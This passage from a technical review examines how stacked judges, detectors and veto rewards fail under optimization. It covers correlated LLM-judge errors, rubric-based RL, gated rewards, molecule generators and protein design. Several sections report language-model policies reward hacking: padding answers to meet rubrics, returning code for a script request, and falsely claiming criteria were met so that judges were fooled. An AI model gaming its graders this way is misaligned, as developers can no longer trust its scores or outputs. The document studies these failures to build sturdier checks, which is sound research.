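| Equally accurate, independent errors | 8% | 92% | 0.8% |
| Another leading model | 60% | 96% | 5.1% |
| Small open-weight model | 45% | 67% | 5.5% |

The small model repeats fewer of the first judge's errors, but it disagrees with a third of the correct verdicts. The leading model is the better second veto despite the high correlation, but neither model comes close to the result that independence would give.

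Wrong labels could explain some of the correlation. If 5% of the labels were wrong, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would show an error correlation of about 0.56 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that wrong labels matter less. The same doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested a cheaper kind of judge called a decision model. On 82 of 83 confident errors by this judge, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. The paper treats these as shared errors, and most may be, but such close agreement could also mean that some of the labels are wrong.

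It is also unclear how general the link with capability is. On a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were still highly correlated, at 0.60. But the correlation among three Google models was 0.32, close to the 0.29 among small open-weight models.

### A panel of three judges during training

These measurements use ordinary outputs, which nobody had optimized to fool the judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied outputs under optimization pressure. They trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A single verifier model decided which criteria an answer met, and this determined the reward. At regular intervals, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and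 Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks did not affect the training.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier had credited since the previous check, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving.

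The panel rejected many outputs that the training verifier wrongly accepted, so these models do not share all their failures. The method cannot show how many they do share, because a wrong credit goes uncounted if even one panel member makes the same mistake as the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the whole panel may share some of the verifier's failures.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the two made nearly identical kinds of mistake. In about a third of the wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another third, the answer had not stated or supported what was credited. In the rest, the answer's content was related to the criterion but did not meet it. Two verifiers can make the same kinds of mistake on different answers, but an exploit of this kind found by searching against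 one verifier has a good chance of working on the other.

The most important shared failure came from the rubrics. The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, even though the training had used the strong verifier. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalized mistakes or unwanted content. Judges from different developers can therefore fail together because they follow the same incomplete instructions.

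### What makes vetoes differ

Superficial differences between judges do little to keep them from making the same errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and adding the second increased the panel's effective size by just 0.11 judges. On their main dataset, two judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than two with different styles.

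Combining detectors that read different inputs looks more promising. The four detectors that Granese and colleagues combined all read the classifier's raw scores. When they added a fifth that reads statistical patterns in the image itself, AUROC on one set of weak attacks rose from 82.3% to 89.9%, although the new detector alone scored 83.0%. The share of natural images wrongly flagged fell from 60% to 34%. These attacks targeted only the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the larger combination would withstand attacks aimed at all five detectors.

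For the molecule generator, a veto trained on animal tests could catch errors in one trained on cell cultures, because a compound missing from one set of results may appear in the other. A network that takes a molecule's three-dimensional shape as input could catch errors missed by one that takes its written formula. An exact check, such as the exact fractions that Georgiev and colleagues used, is better still where one exists, because it has no learned errors to share with another veto. But an exact check can still test for the wrong thing, and nobody has one for liver damage.

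### Measuring shared failure

The most useful number for a designer is the chance that a bad output passes the second veto after passing the first. To estimate it, the designer collects outputs that pass the first veto, identifies the bad ones with a laboratory test or careful human review, and measures what fraction of them pass the second. The designer should also measure what fraction of the good outputs pass the second veto, since that veto's usefulness depends on both rates.

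Measuring how often the second veto misses bad outputs that passed the first takes many such outputs. If it stops all 30 in a sample, its true miss rate on them could still be about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes a sample of about 300, all of them stopped.

An overall correlation is a poor measure of whether vetoes fail on the same outputs. Hossain and colleagues simulated a case in which a biased subgroup of judges made the majority wrong on a fifth of the examples. The correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent although its decisions had become less reliable.

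The outputs must also come from the search the designer plans to use. For best-of-n search, the designer can draw them from the generator. For gradient search, the attacks by He and colleagues showed that images that fool one detector are weak evidence of how hard it is to fool three, so the designer has to run the search against all the vetoes together and have people or laboratories check what gets through.

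## Whether vetoes hold during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning optimizes against the vetoes for hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step changes the generator. If the generator happens to produce an output that wrongly passes the vetoes, that output can earn a high reward, and the next update makes similar outputs more common. Such outputs stay rare in best-of-n search, which doesn't change the generator, but in reinforcement learning their rarity protects the vetoes only at the start of training.

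### Training on a combined reward

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO to train the generator, which researchers call the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and a reward function scores them. GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}.$$

It then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and the others less probable. The designer can also penalize the policy for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is equivalent to sampling with an exponent of $1/\beta$. Several of the experiments used no penalty, so their exponent had no limit.

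The reward is often a weighted average of a language model's verdicts on the criteria in a rubric, as in the earlier study with three judges. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one requires the answer to advise taking a sick infant to hospital. An answer that omits this advice but meets the other nine criteria scores 0.9, while one that includes it and meets six others scores 0.7, so training favours the answer without the advice.

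*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the averaged reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and paraphrasing an answer changed it by about one point.

The paper then reports training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on such rewards. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, scored on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

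One remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if all of its criteria hold. Each group is then a small product of vetoes. If the criteria hold independently with probabilities $p_j$, and group $k$ has a share $W_k$ of the total weight, the gain in expected reward from improving criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W_k\prod_{j\in k,\; j\neq i} p_j.$$

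Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds little reward as long as the hard criteria in its group are usually unmet. The paper's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delaying urgent care", that voids the group.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and averaged | 32.1 | 26.0 |
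| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But a single overall score, with no explicit vetoes, did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version with partial credit for each group. The benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and all-or-nothing credit is only one way to do that.

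Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. The result also qualifies that finding, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the same decline to averaging. Both explanations are probably right, since every trained version in the table remained far below the untrained model.

A penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ that kept the policy close to the original model restored appropriateness, but coverage also returned to roughly its starting level because the policy had almost stopped learning.

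### Multiplying a reward by a veto

A veto reward multiplies the average $r(x)$ by one or more yes-or-no checks $s_j(x)$:

$$r_{\text{veto}}(x) = r(x)\prod_j s_j(x).$$

In the infant example, the answer that omits the hospital now scores 0 instead of 0.9, and the other answer still scores 0.7. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier projects used rewards of this kind effectively: "rubric anchors" (Huang and colleagues, 2025) and AdvancedIF (2026), a project on instruction following.

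Giving an output a reward of zero does not make its probability zero. In the formula $p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, a vetoed output still has a factor of $e^0 = 1$, so it becomes rare only as other outputs gain probability. If every answer in a group scores zero, every advantage $A_i$ is zero, and GRPO does nothing to discourage the violation.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out two problems with multiplying the reward by zero after a violation. It raises a negative reward to zero, which helps the violator, and it makes two violations count no more than one. If a penalty is subtracted instead, an agent with an unbounded reward may find a violation that adds more reward than the penalty removes. The paper's agent avoids these problems by learning separate estimates of its future reward and its future violations. In CARE the average lies between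 zero and one, so only the problem with repeated violations remains, and an answer that contains two exploits gains nothing from dropping one.

### Vetoes added as exploits appear

CARE revises its rubrics during training. Each prompt has its own rubric and a reference answer, which GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the rubric. Li, Song and colleagues kept only references that two other models both accepted. At each step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with the reference, because under strong selection exploits end up among the highest-scoring answers.

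If the answer meets a criterion only by exploiting its wording, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a "resist" check that vetoes the exploit. Otherwise it turns the main difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy returned Python code, and the judge added a check that the script was for a broadcast.

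The table compares versions trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base on two benchmarks. Arena-Hard tests difficult open-ended requests, and InfoBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

| Version | Arena-Hard | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 |
| Fixed rubrics with two generic anti-exploit rules | 2.4 | 82.0 |
| Exploit repairs, resist checks averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 |
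| Exploit repairs, resist checks as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 |
| Exploit repairs with vetoes but no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 |
| Sharper criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 |

Enforcing the same kind of check by veto instead of averaging improved scores on both InfoBench and Arena-Hard. When Li, Song and colleagues averaged the checks in, the policy could make up for a violation with points from other criteria. That version did slightly worse on InfoBench than fixed rubrics with no repairs. But most of the full method's gain on Arena-Hard came from the sharper criteria, since the policy trained with them reached 9.3 without any resist checks.

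Li, Song and colleagues also tracked how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to the references over 300 training steps. With fixed rubrics, this win rate peaked near step 100 and then fell. With sharper criteria alone it peaked around step 200, and with the generic rules it began to decline after about step 220. Only the full method was still improving at step 300, when its win rate reached 47%.

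Continual repair, rather than the veto, seems to have prevented a decline. The two versions that repaired exploits with reference answers both held relatively steady, whether they enforced the resist checks by veto or by averaging, though the veto version levelled off higher. The test was fairly short for a method that patches prompts one at a time. A revised rubric takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later, so each prompt went through at most two or three rounds of repair.

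A veto depends on the judge identifying exploits accurately. Leading models that reviewed the judge's decisions agreed with 95% of those made with a reference answer and 65% of those made without one. Human reviewers agreed with 99% and 67%. Li, Song and colleagues warn that a veto amplifies a badly specified constraint, and their results support this. Without reference answers, the version with vetoes scored 77.4 on InfoBench, well below the score with fixed rubrics.

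Suppose one of ten checks is mistaken. A good answer fails only that check, while a poor answer passes that check and four others. If the checks are averaged, the good answer scores 0.9 and the poor one 0.5. If the mistaken check is a veto, the good answer scores 0 and the poor one still scores 0.5, so training moves the policy towards the poor answer.

### An image veto that pays nothing for passing

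In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a narrower veto to train the image generator FLUX.2. Their main reward was a model of human preferences trained on about five million votes. When they optimized this reward alone, it kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They added rewards for including what the prompt asked for and, where the prompt called for strict adherence, for leaving out anything it didn't ask for.

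They then examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each exploit and used the detectors to change the preference reward $z$:

$$\bar z = z - v\max(z,0).$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $z$ is scaled so that an average image scores 0. If an image has garbled text, a preference reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.8 stays at −0.8. Plain multiplication would have raised the −0.8 to 0, in effect rewarding the garbled text.

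An image that passes the detectors earns no extra reward. Ban and colleagues chose this design so that the detectors would not become new targets for the policy to exploit. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained generator won against the original, for each of the two preference models used as the main reward in training.

| Use of the detectors | Own preference model | Public preference model |
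|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Extra reward for passing | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| One-sided veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors made it much worse than using no detectors, and with the public preference model it fell below the original. The veto avoided that damage but did not improve the overall win rate. It may still have reduced the exploits, because clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins, compared with 3% for the model without detectors. Averaging the weights of those two models gave the best results, 0.660 and 0.626. All figures come from a single random seed.

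This veto is also partial because it cancels only the preference reward. An image with garbled text can still receive a positive total reward if it includes every requested object.

Ban and colleagues applied each detector only to prompts where its exploit would be a fault, since photographic realism is correct when the user asks for a photograph. Applying the detectors to every prompt reduced the win rate from 0.635 to 0.559 with their own preference model, but made almost no difference with the public one. The drop with their own model is another case of a veto doing harm where its constraint should not apply.

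### When both factors can veto

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested a product of two accurate rewards. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. In one version, they combined the rewards by taking the smaller of the two. For yes-or-no rewards this equals their product, so each can veto the other.

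They also tested a one-way gate, which credits brevity only when the answer is correct. With $C$ for correctness and $B$ for brevity, both 0 or 1, their gate was

$$R = C\,\frac{1+B}{2}.$$

A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer 0.5, and a short correct answer 1. The table shows the share of held-out problems each model solved within four tries and the average length of its answers in tokens.

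| Reward | Solved, 1.7B | Length, 1.7B | Solved, 4B | Length, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.14 | 479 | 0.08 | 497 |
| Correctness alone | 0.48 | 328 | 0.63 | 310 |
| Average of the two | 0.14 | 9 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.14 | 9 | 0.22 | 9 |
| One-way gate | 0.45 | 220 | 0.58 | 175 |

The minimum did no better than the average. Models trained with either one stopped reasoning and wrote only a guess, about nine tokens long. Models trained with the gate were three to five percentage points less accurate than models trained on correctness alone, and their answers were 33% to 44% shorter.

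The minimum rewards only answers that are both correct and short, yet training with it produced fewer of them than training with the gate, at 12.5% against 16.4% on the smaller model and 20.5% against 33.2% on the larger one. The policy had therefore learned a strategy that was poor even as measured by the minimum, rather than one that exploited a flaw in the reward.

A simplified version of their theory shows what was missing. Suppose the policy chooses between guessing briefly and working the problem out. A brief guess is always short and is correct with probability $\eta$. Working it out gives a short correct answer with the same probability $\eta$, and otherwise gives a long correct answer with probability $\rho$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the expected rewards are:

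| Rule | Guess briefly | Work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One-way gate | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Averaging favours guessing because a short answer is easier to produce than a correct one. The minimum favours neither strategy, since a long correct answer earns the same as a wrong one. Only the gate rewards working the problem out. Li, Woo and colleagues proved that in their two-strategy model, training with the gate converges to working the problem out from any starting point, provided that doing so sometimes succeeds.

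In the real runs, the minimum probably pushed the policy towards guessing. Before training, fewer than 1% of the models' answers were both correct and short, because nearly all their reasoning was long. Short guesses were correct more often than that, so they received more reward. Once the policy wrote only nine tokens, there was no reasoning left for the reward to reinforce.

The brevity factor wrongly rejected almost every correct answer that the untrained models could write. Brevity was a preference, but taking the minimum made it a requirement. A designer can avoid this by reserving vetoes for conditions an output must meet to have any value, and using the other rewards to adjust the scores of outputs that pass.

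Reducing the weight on the easier reward is less dependable, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and one earns a small bonus $w$, the division cancels $w$. That answer's advantage is then $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.001. In a second experiment, Li, Woo and colleagues deliberately introduced a grading flaw by giving a bonus for negative final answers. The smaller model ended up giving almost all negative answers at every weight they tried from 0.1 to 0.5. On the larger model, a weight of 0.1 prevented this, but the same weight failed when the bonus was for brevity.

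*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria during training. Li, Woo and colleagues tried a version of this while rewarding correctness, brevity and negative answers at once. Dropout and averaging both kept only 4% to 5% of the accuracy from training on correctness alone, while the gate kept 82% on one model and 90% on the other. This was a harsh test of dropout, which was designed for long rubrics, because there were only two easy rewards to drop.

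The gate also worked for programs, where the second reward was for running quickly. With averaging, the smaller model solved 10% of the problems within four tries, compared with 33% with the correctness reward alone and 36% with the gate. Some averaged runs ended with programs that exited almost immediately without solving anything.

The choice of which reward should act as the gate was obvious in these tests. When it isn't, Li, Woo and colleagues suggest briefly training a copy of the model on each reward alone and choosing the reward that moves it least from the original. The brevity, speed and negative-answer rewards moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, because they led to answers the original would hardly ever write. The researchers caution that a reward that moves the model only slightly may still not match what the designer wants.

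Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, arrived at a similar gate after a failure. He had trained a model to search for information before answering, with a reward that added correctness to several measures of good search behaviour. By step 1,000 the reward had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from about 27% to 20%. Training later collapsed, and collapsed again after he doubled the limit on answer length.

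Verma's fix multiplied the behaviour terms by $F\sigma(F)$, where $F$ measures the answer's overlap with the correct one and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the smooth version of a capped veto. This factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so nearly correct answers still earn some credit for good behaviour. With this change, the reward hacking stopped. But in a later comparison, a version without the factor did not collapse either, though its results were worse, so the factor was probably not the only thing preventing collapse.

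Some of Verma's behaviour terms are penalties, such as those for repeated searches, and the gate switches these off too when the answer is wrong. A dozen needless searches therefore lower the reward for a correct answer but not for a wrong one. This is the sign problem again, and a designer who wants to discourage waste in all cases has to leave the penalty outside the gate.

### Gates that stay shut

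Strict vetoes require more draws in rejection sampling, but in reinforcement learning they can stop the policy from learning. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers passes every veto, a group of $n$ answers contains no passing answer with probability $(1-p)^n$, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. With eight answers per group, this happens 66% of the time at a pass rate of 5% and 92% of the time at 1%. Ten independent checks that each pass 70% of answers have a joint pass rate of 2.8%, so 80% of groups contain no passing answer.

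*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came close to this when it merged a whole rubric into one all-or-nothing group. In about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers, every answer then got the same reward. Appropriateness matched ProRubric's, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, which is consistent with a weaker learning signal. ProRubric instead divides each rubric into two to five groups and adds up their scores, so a high score in one group can make up for failure in another. Its answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

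A gate can also be shut for some prompts and open for others. Only about 5% of the mathematics problems had a negative correct answer, so the minimum of correctness and negativity could give a reward only on those. The smaller model stalled at 39% of problems solved, compared with 48% when trained on correctness alone. The larger model fell to 5% and gave negative answers 76% of the time. On most problems every reply earned zero, so answering negatively didn't reduce the reward, and on the rest only negative answers could earn any. The one-way gate, which still rewarded correct positive answers, matched training on correctness alone.

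Even a one-way gate fails if the policy almost never meets the condition that opens it. Verma warns that his gate would then give no guidance on behaviour, and suggests training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Partial credit makes some exploits possible again, so it is better suited to a condition that is hard to meet than to one that is easy to fake.

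### Gates that the policy can fool

Li, Woo and colleagues checked answers against known solutions and programs against tests, so the policy had little chance of passing the gate with incorrect output. CARE's resist checks and the image detectors depend on a model's judgement, and over long training the policy can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Qwen3-32B judged a policy's answers to science questions against rubrics. The policy had first learned from answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubrics. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly wrote that its answers met the criteria without supplying the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75% of its answers for such language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore mere claims, the policy's overall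 score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

A second policy first went through on-policy distillation, in which a teacher gives feedback on the student's own answers. After the same number of steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The starting distribution therefore strongly affected whether the policy learned the exploit.

A false claim that fools a judge on an averaged criterion would also fool the same judge on a veto, where it would earn more reward. If an answer already meets nine of ten criteria, a false claim that passes the tenth raises the reward from 0.9 to 1 when the criteria are averaged, but from 0 to 1 when the tenth is a veto.

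## Whether a check kept out of the search catches the failures

A designer can multiply a spare veto into the product, which lets the search optimize against it and changes which outputs the search finds. The designer can instead use the veto as a held-out check to measure how good the finished outputs are, like the panel of three judges in the earlier study of rubric rewards.

### What each use gives the designer

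Suppose two vetoes estimate the same true score, with log scores $\log t + e_1$ and $\log t + e_2$, and the search optimizes only the first. If truth and errors follow normal distributions and the errors are independent of the truth, each unit of increase in the first score brings an average increase in the second of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log t)+\mathrm{Cov}(e_1,e_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log t)+\mathrm{Var}(e_1)}.$$

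If the two errors are also independent of each other, their covariance is zero and the second score rises as fast as the true one. When the first error has a quarter of the variance of the truth, a rise of 1 in the first score comes with a rise of 0.8 in both the second score and the true score. The gap of 0.2 between the two scores then equals the overstatement of progress in the search. If the errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second score rises by 0.9, so the gap is 0.1, only half of the overstatement.

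Moving the second veto into the product improves the search. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, 89% of a gain in the combined score is real, up from 80%. But the designer no longer has a score that was kept out of the search.

The earlier scored example shows the same trade-off. The table shows what the designer ends up with after 10,000 draws if a second veto with independent errors joins the product, or if it only checks the winner:

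| Use of the second veto | Genuine output | Fooling output | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| In the product | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Check on the winner | 37% | 0.06% | 63% |

Best-of-n search therefore makes better use of a veto inside the product than of one held out as a check. The held-out check is wasteful, but the designer can tell from its 63% rejection rate that the search is selecting candidates the first veto should have rejected.

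A check can catch more failures when it is kept out of a gradient search. The attacks by He and colleagues suggest that a detector that stops most fooling outputs when it is outside the search may stop very few once the search targets it directly.

### Molecules scored by other classifiers

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, pointed out failures that the usual measures of molecule generators miss. One of their experiments cleanly tests a held-out check. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) described its design and repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

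The experiment used three public datasets, each listing which molecules are active against one protein. The researchers split each dataset into random halves and trained three random forests, classifiers in which many decision trees vote and the score is the share that vote "active":

- The optimization classifier learned from the first half, and the search maximized its score.
- The model control learned from the same half, but with a different random seed.
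- The data control learned from the second half.

Three search methods ran ten times each on every dataset. The optimization score climbed, while both control scores levelled off at lower values and sometimes fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the original paper, reports that the gap was larger for the data control than for the model control. This fits the formula above, since classifiers that learn from the same molecules share more of their errors. The smaller gap for the model control means that this control was worse at exposing the molecules' faults, not that the molecules were better.

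Langevin and colleagues objected that the classifiers' scores might have differed before any search began. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and compared the scores. Among the molecules with the highest optimization scores, the optimization and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average. For EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target, the top optimization scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, while the data control scores for the same molecules were below 0.2. At each step of the search, the control scores stayed within the range expected from these existing differences.

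They blame the classifiers, not the search methods. The EGFR dataset has 842 molecules and only 40 active ones, so after the split each classifier had about 18 active examples to learn from. Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed closely about ordinary molecules. For one, they put one molecule from each pair of similar molecules into each half of the data. For the other, they used larger forests whose trees could not single out individual molecules. The gap between optimization and control scores largely disappeared. (They also started the searches from the molecules they had set aside, instead of from a random sample of a large database, and this may explain part of the improvement.)

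The objection changes the explanation for the failure but doesn't make the score reliable. If one classifier scores a molecule at 0.55 and an equally good classifier scores it at 0.2, the higher score is probably too high, whether a search or a chemist produced the molecule. This is another instance of the winner's curse. The result does offer an early warning, because a designer can compare two classifiers on ordinary molecules before running a search and expect trouble if they disagree about the top scorers.

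Even on the tasks where all three scores rose together, one search method produced molecules that were nothing like drugs, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three forests took the same description of a molecule as input and predicted the same property. None estimated whether a molecule was stable or could be made, so holding two of them out of the search could not catch this failure.

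Renz and colleagues suggested stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. Langevin and colleagues point out that this requires withholding a large part of the dataset for the held-out classifier, which weakens the classifier that guides the search. Losing that much data is a serious problem when there are only 40 active molecules.

### A veto on unfamiliar molecules

The other option is to put the extra check inside the product. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, built a system called DyRAMO that vetoes any molecule too unlike the data its predictors learned from. It searched for EGFR inhibitors that also survive long enough in the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate predictor estimates each property and converts the estimate to a desirability $v_i$ between 0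 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \ge \rho_i \text{ for every property } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $w_i$ set each property's importance. $s_i$ is the molecule's similarity to its closest match in predictor $i$'s training data, measured as the number of structural features the two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them. With equal weights, a molecule with desirabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores about 0.80. If its similarity to the activity data is 0.65 and the threshold $\rho_i$ is 0.66, it scores 0.

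This veto has two advantages over a learned one. A computer calculates the similarity exactly, so the search has no estimation error to exploit. The veto is also yes-or-no, so resembling the training data more than the threshold requires doesn't raise a molecule's score. But similarity is only a proxy for the predictor's accuracy. Chemists know of many "activity cliffs", where two nearly identical molecules differ greatly in activity, and Yoshizawa and colleagues warn that the veto may not work as intended in such cases.

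Choosing the thresholds is difficult because the three regions may not overlap. If the thresholds are too high, no molecule can satisfy all of them, and if they are too low, the veto does nothing. DyRAMO tries a set of thresholds, runs a full molecule search with them, and rates the result by

$$\text{DSS} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\rho_i)\right)^{1/n} \times \bar R_{\text{top}},$$

where $u_i$ converts each threshold to a rating between 0 and 1 and $\bar R_{\text{top}}$ is the average reward of the top 10% of molecules. After ten random attempts, a statistical model of the earlier results picks the next thresholds to try, for 30 more runs. The final thresholds were 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability.

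The search reached high predicted values with or without the veto, but only with it did the best designs contain the ring structure typical of EGFR inhibitors. The molecules found without it looked nothing like known inhibitors. Yoshizawa and colleagues then removed approved drugs from the predictors' training data and reran the system, which produced one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that linked the three datasets, and the system rediscovered several of these that were known inhibitors and that laboratories had already measured as potent.

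These rediscoveries are the study's best evidence, because they rely on measurements that were not in the predictors' training data. They are still weaker evidence than tests of new molecules would be. The veto favours close relatives of known inhibitors, so some rediscoveries are expected. The generator was also trained on about 224,000 molecules from a public database, which may have included gefitinib. Yoshizawa and colleagues report no laboratory tests of new designs.

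The veto required 40 searches instead of one, and it rules out any good drug that is unlike the training data. It also became weaker as the number of properties grew. With 13 properties, most of the thresholds ended up low, because few molecules resemble 13 datasets at once.

The way DyRAMO sets the thresholds creates a subtler problem. Suppose that loosening them lowers the first factor in the DSS from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the top rewards from 0.5 to 0.7. The DSS rises from 0.40 to 0.42, so DyRAMO favors the looser thresholds, even if the extra reward comes entirely from molecules that the predictors overrate. The strictness of the veto is then also under optimization pressure. The first factor limits this loosening, and a held-out classifier could show whether it limits it enough.

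### Proteins that failed in the laboratory

Protein designers regularly test their designs in the laboratory. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (2022), Wicky, Milles and colleagues designed proteins whose identical copies assemble into rings. They started from a random sequence of amino acids and changed it over a few hundred steps to raise a score. The score combined the symmetry of the predicted structure with the confidence of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. No factor in the score favoured sequences that resemble real proteins.

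Wicky and colleagues had bacteria produce 150 designs that AlphaFold2 predicted with high confidence. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the expected size and type of fold. They suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, the protein equivalent of images that fool a classifier.

They then kept the predicted shapes but discarded the sequences. They used ProteinMPNN, a network trained on real proteins, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 to check whether each would fold and assemble as intended. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 (74%) were soluble at high levels, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. Fifty (52%) were about the right size, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of copies in at least 21 (22%). Dauparas, Anishchenko and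 colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, describe the same experiment but count 73 soluble proteins.

Both attempts used AlphaFold2, first as the target of the search and then as a filter on another model's proposals. The same veto was nearly useless in the first role and helpful in the second, which supports the view that the search matters more than the number of vetoes. The search in the first attempt did find shapes that real proteins could adopt, but it made errors in the sequences.

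A held-out predictor would have caught most of these failures before laboratory testing. Wicky and colleagues ran the sequences through an updated version of RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor, which the search had not used. It did not confidently predict structures for most of the original sequences, but it did for almost all of the redesigned ones. This is encouraging because the two predictors do the same job and might have shared more failures. However, about half of the redesigned proteins tested were not the right size, so a confident prediction from the second predictor was much less informative than the lack of one.

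Learned predictors share this problem with scores that estimate physical energy. Dauparas and colleagues report on another set of ring-shaped proteins, with sequences from Rosetta, which searches for the sequence with the lowest estimated energy. Of these, 40% were soluble and none had the right number of copies. With ProteinMPNN sequences, 88% were soluble and 27.7% had the right number of copies. Rosetta did about as well as ProteinMPNN on a set of protein cages, but only after experts had spent more than a week removing unwanted changes from its designs by hand.

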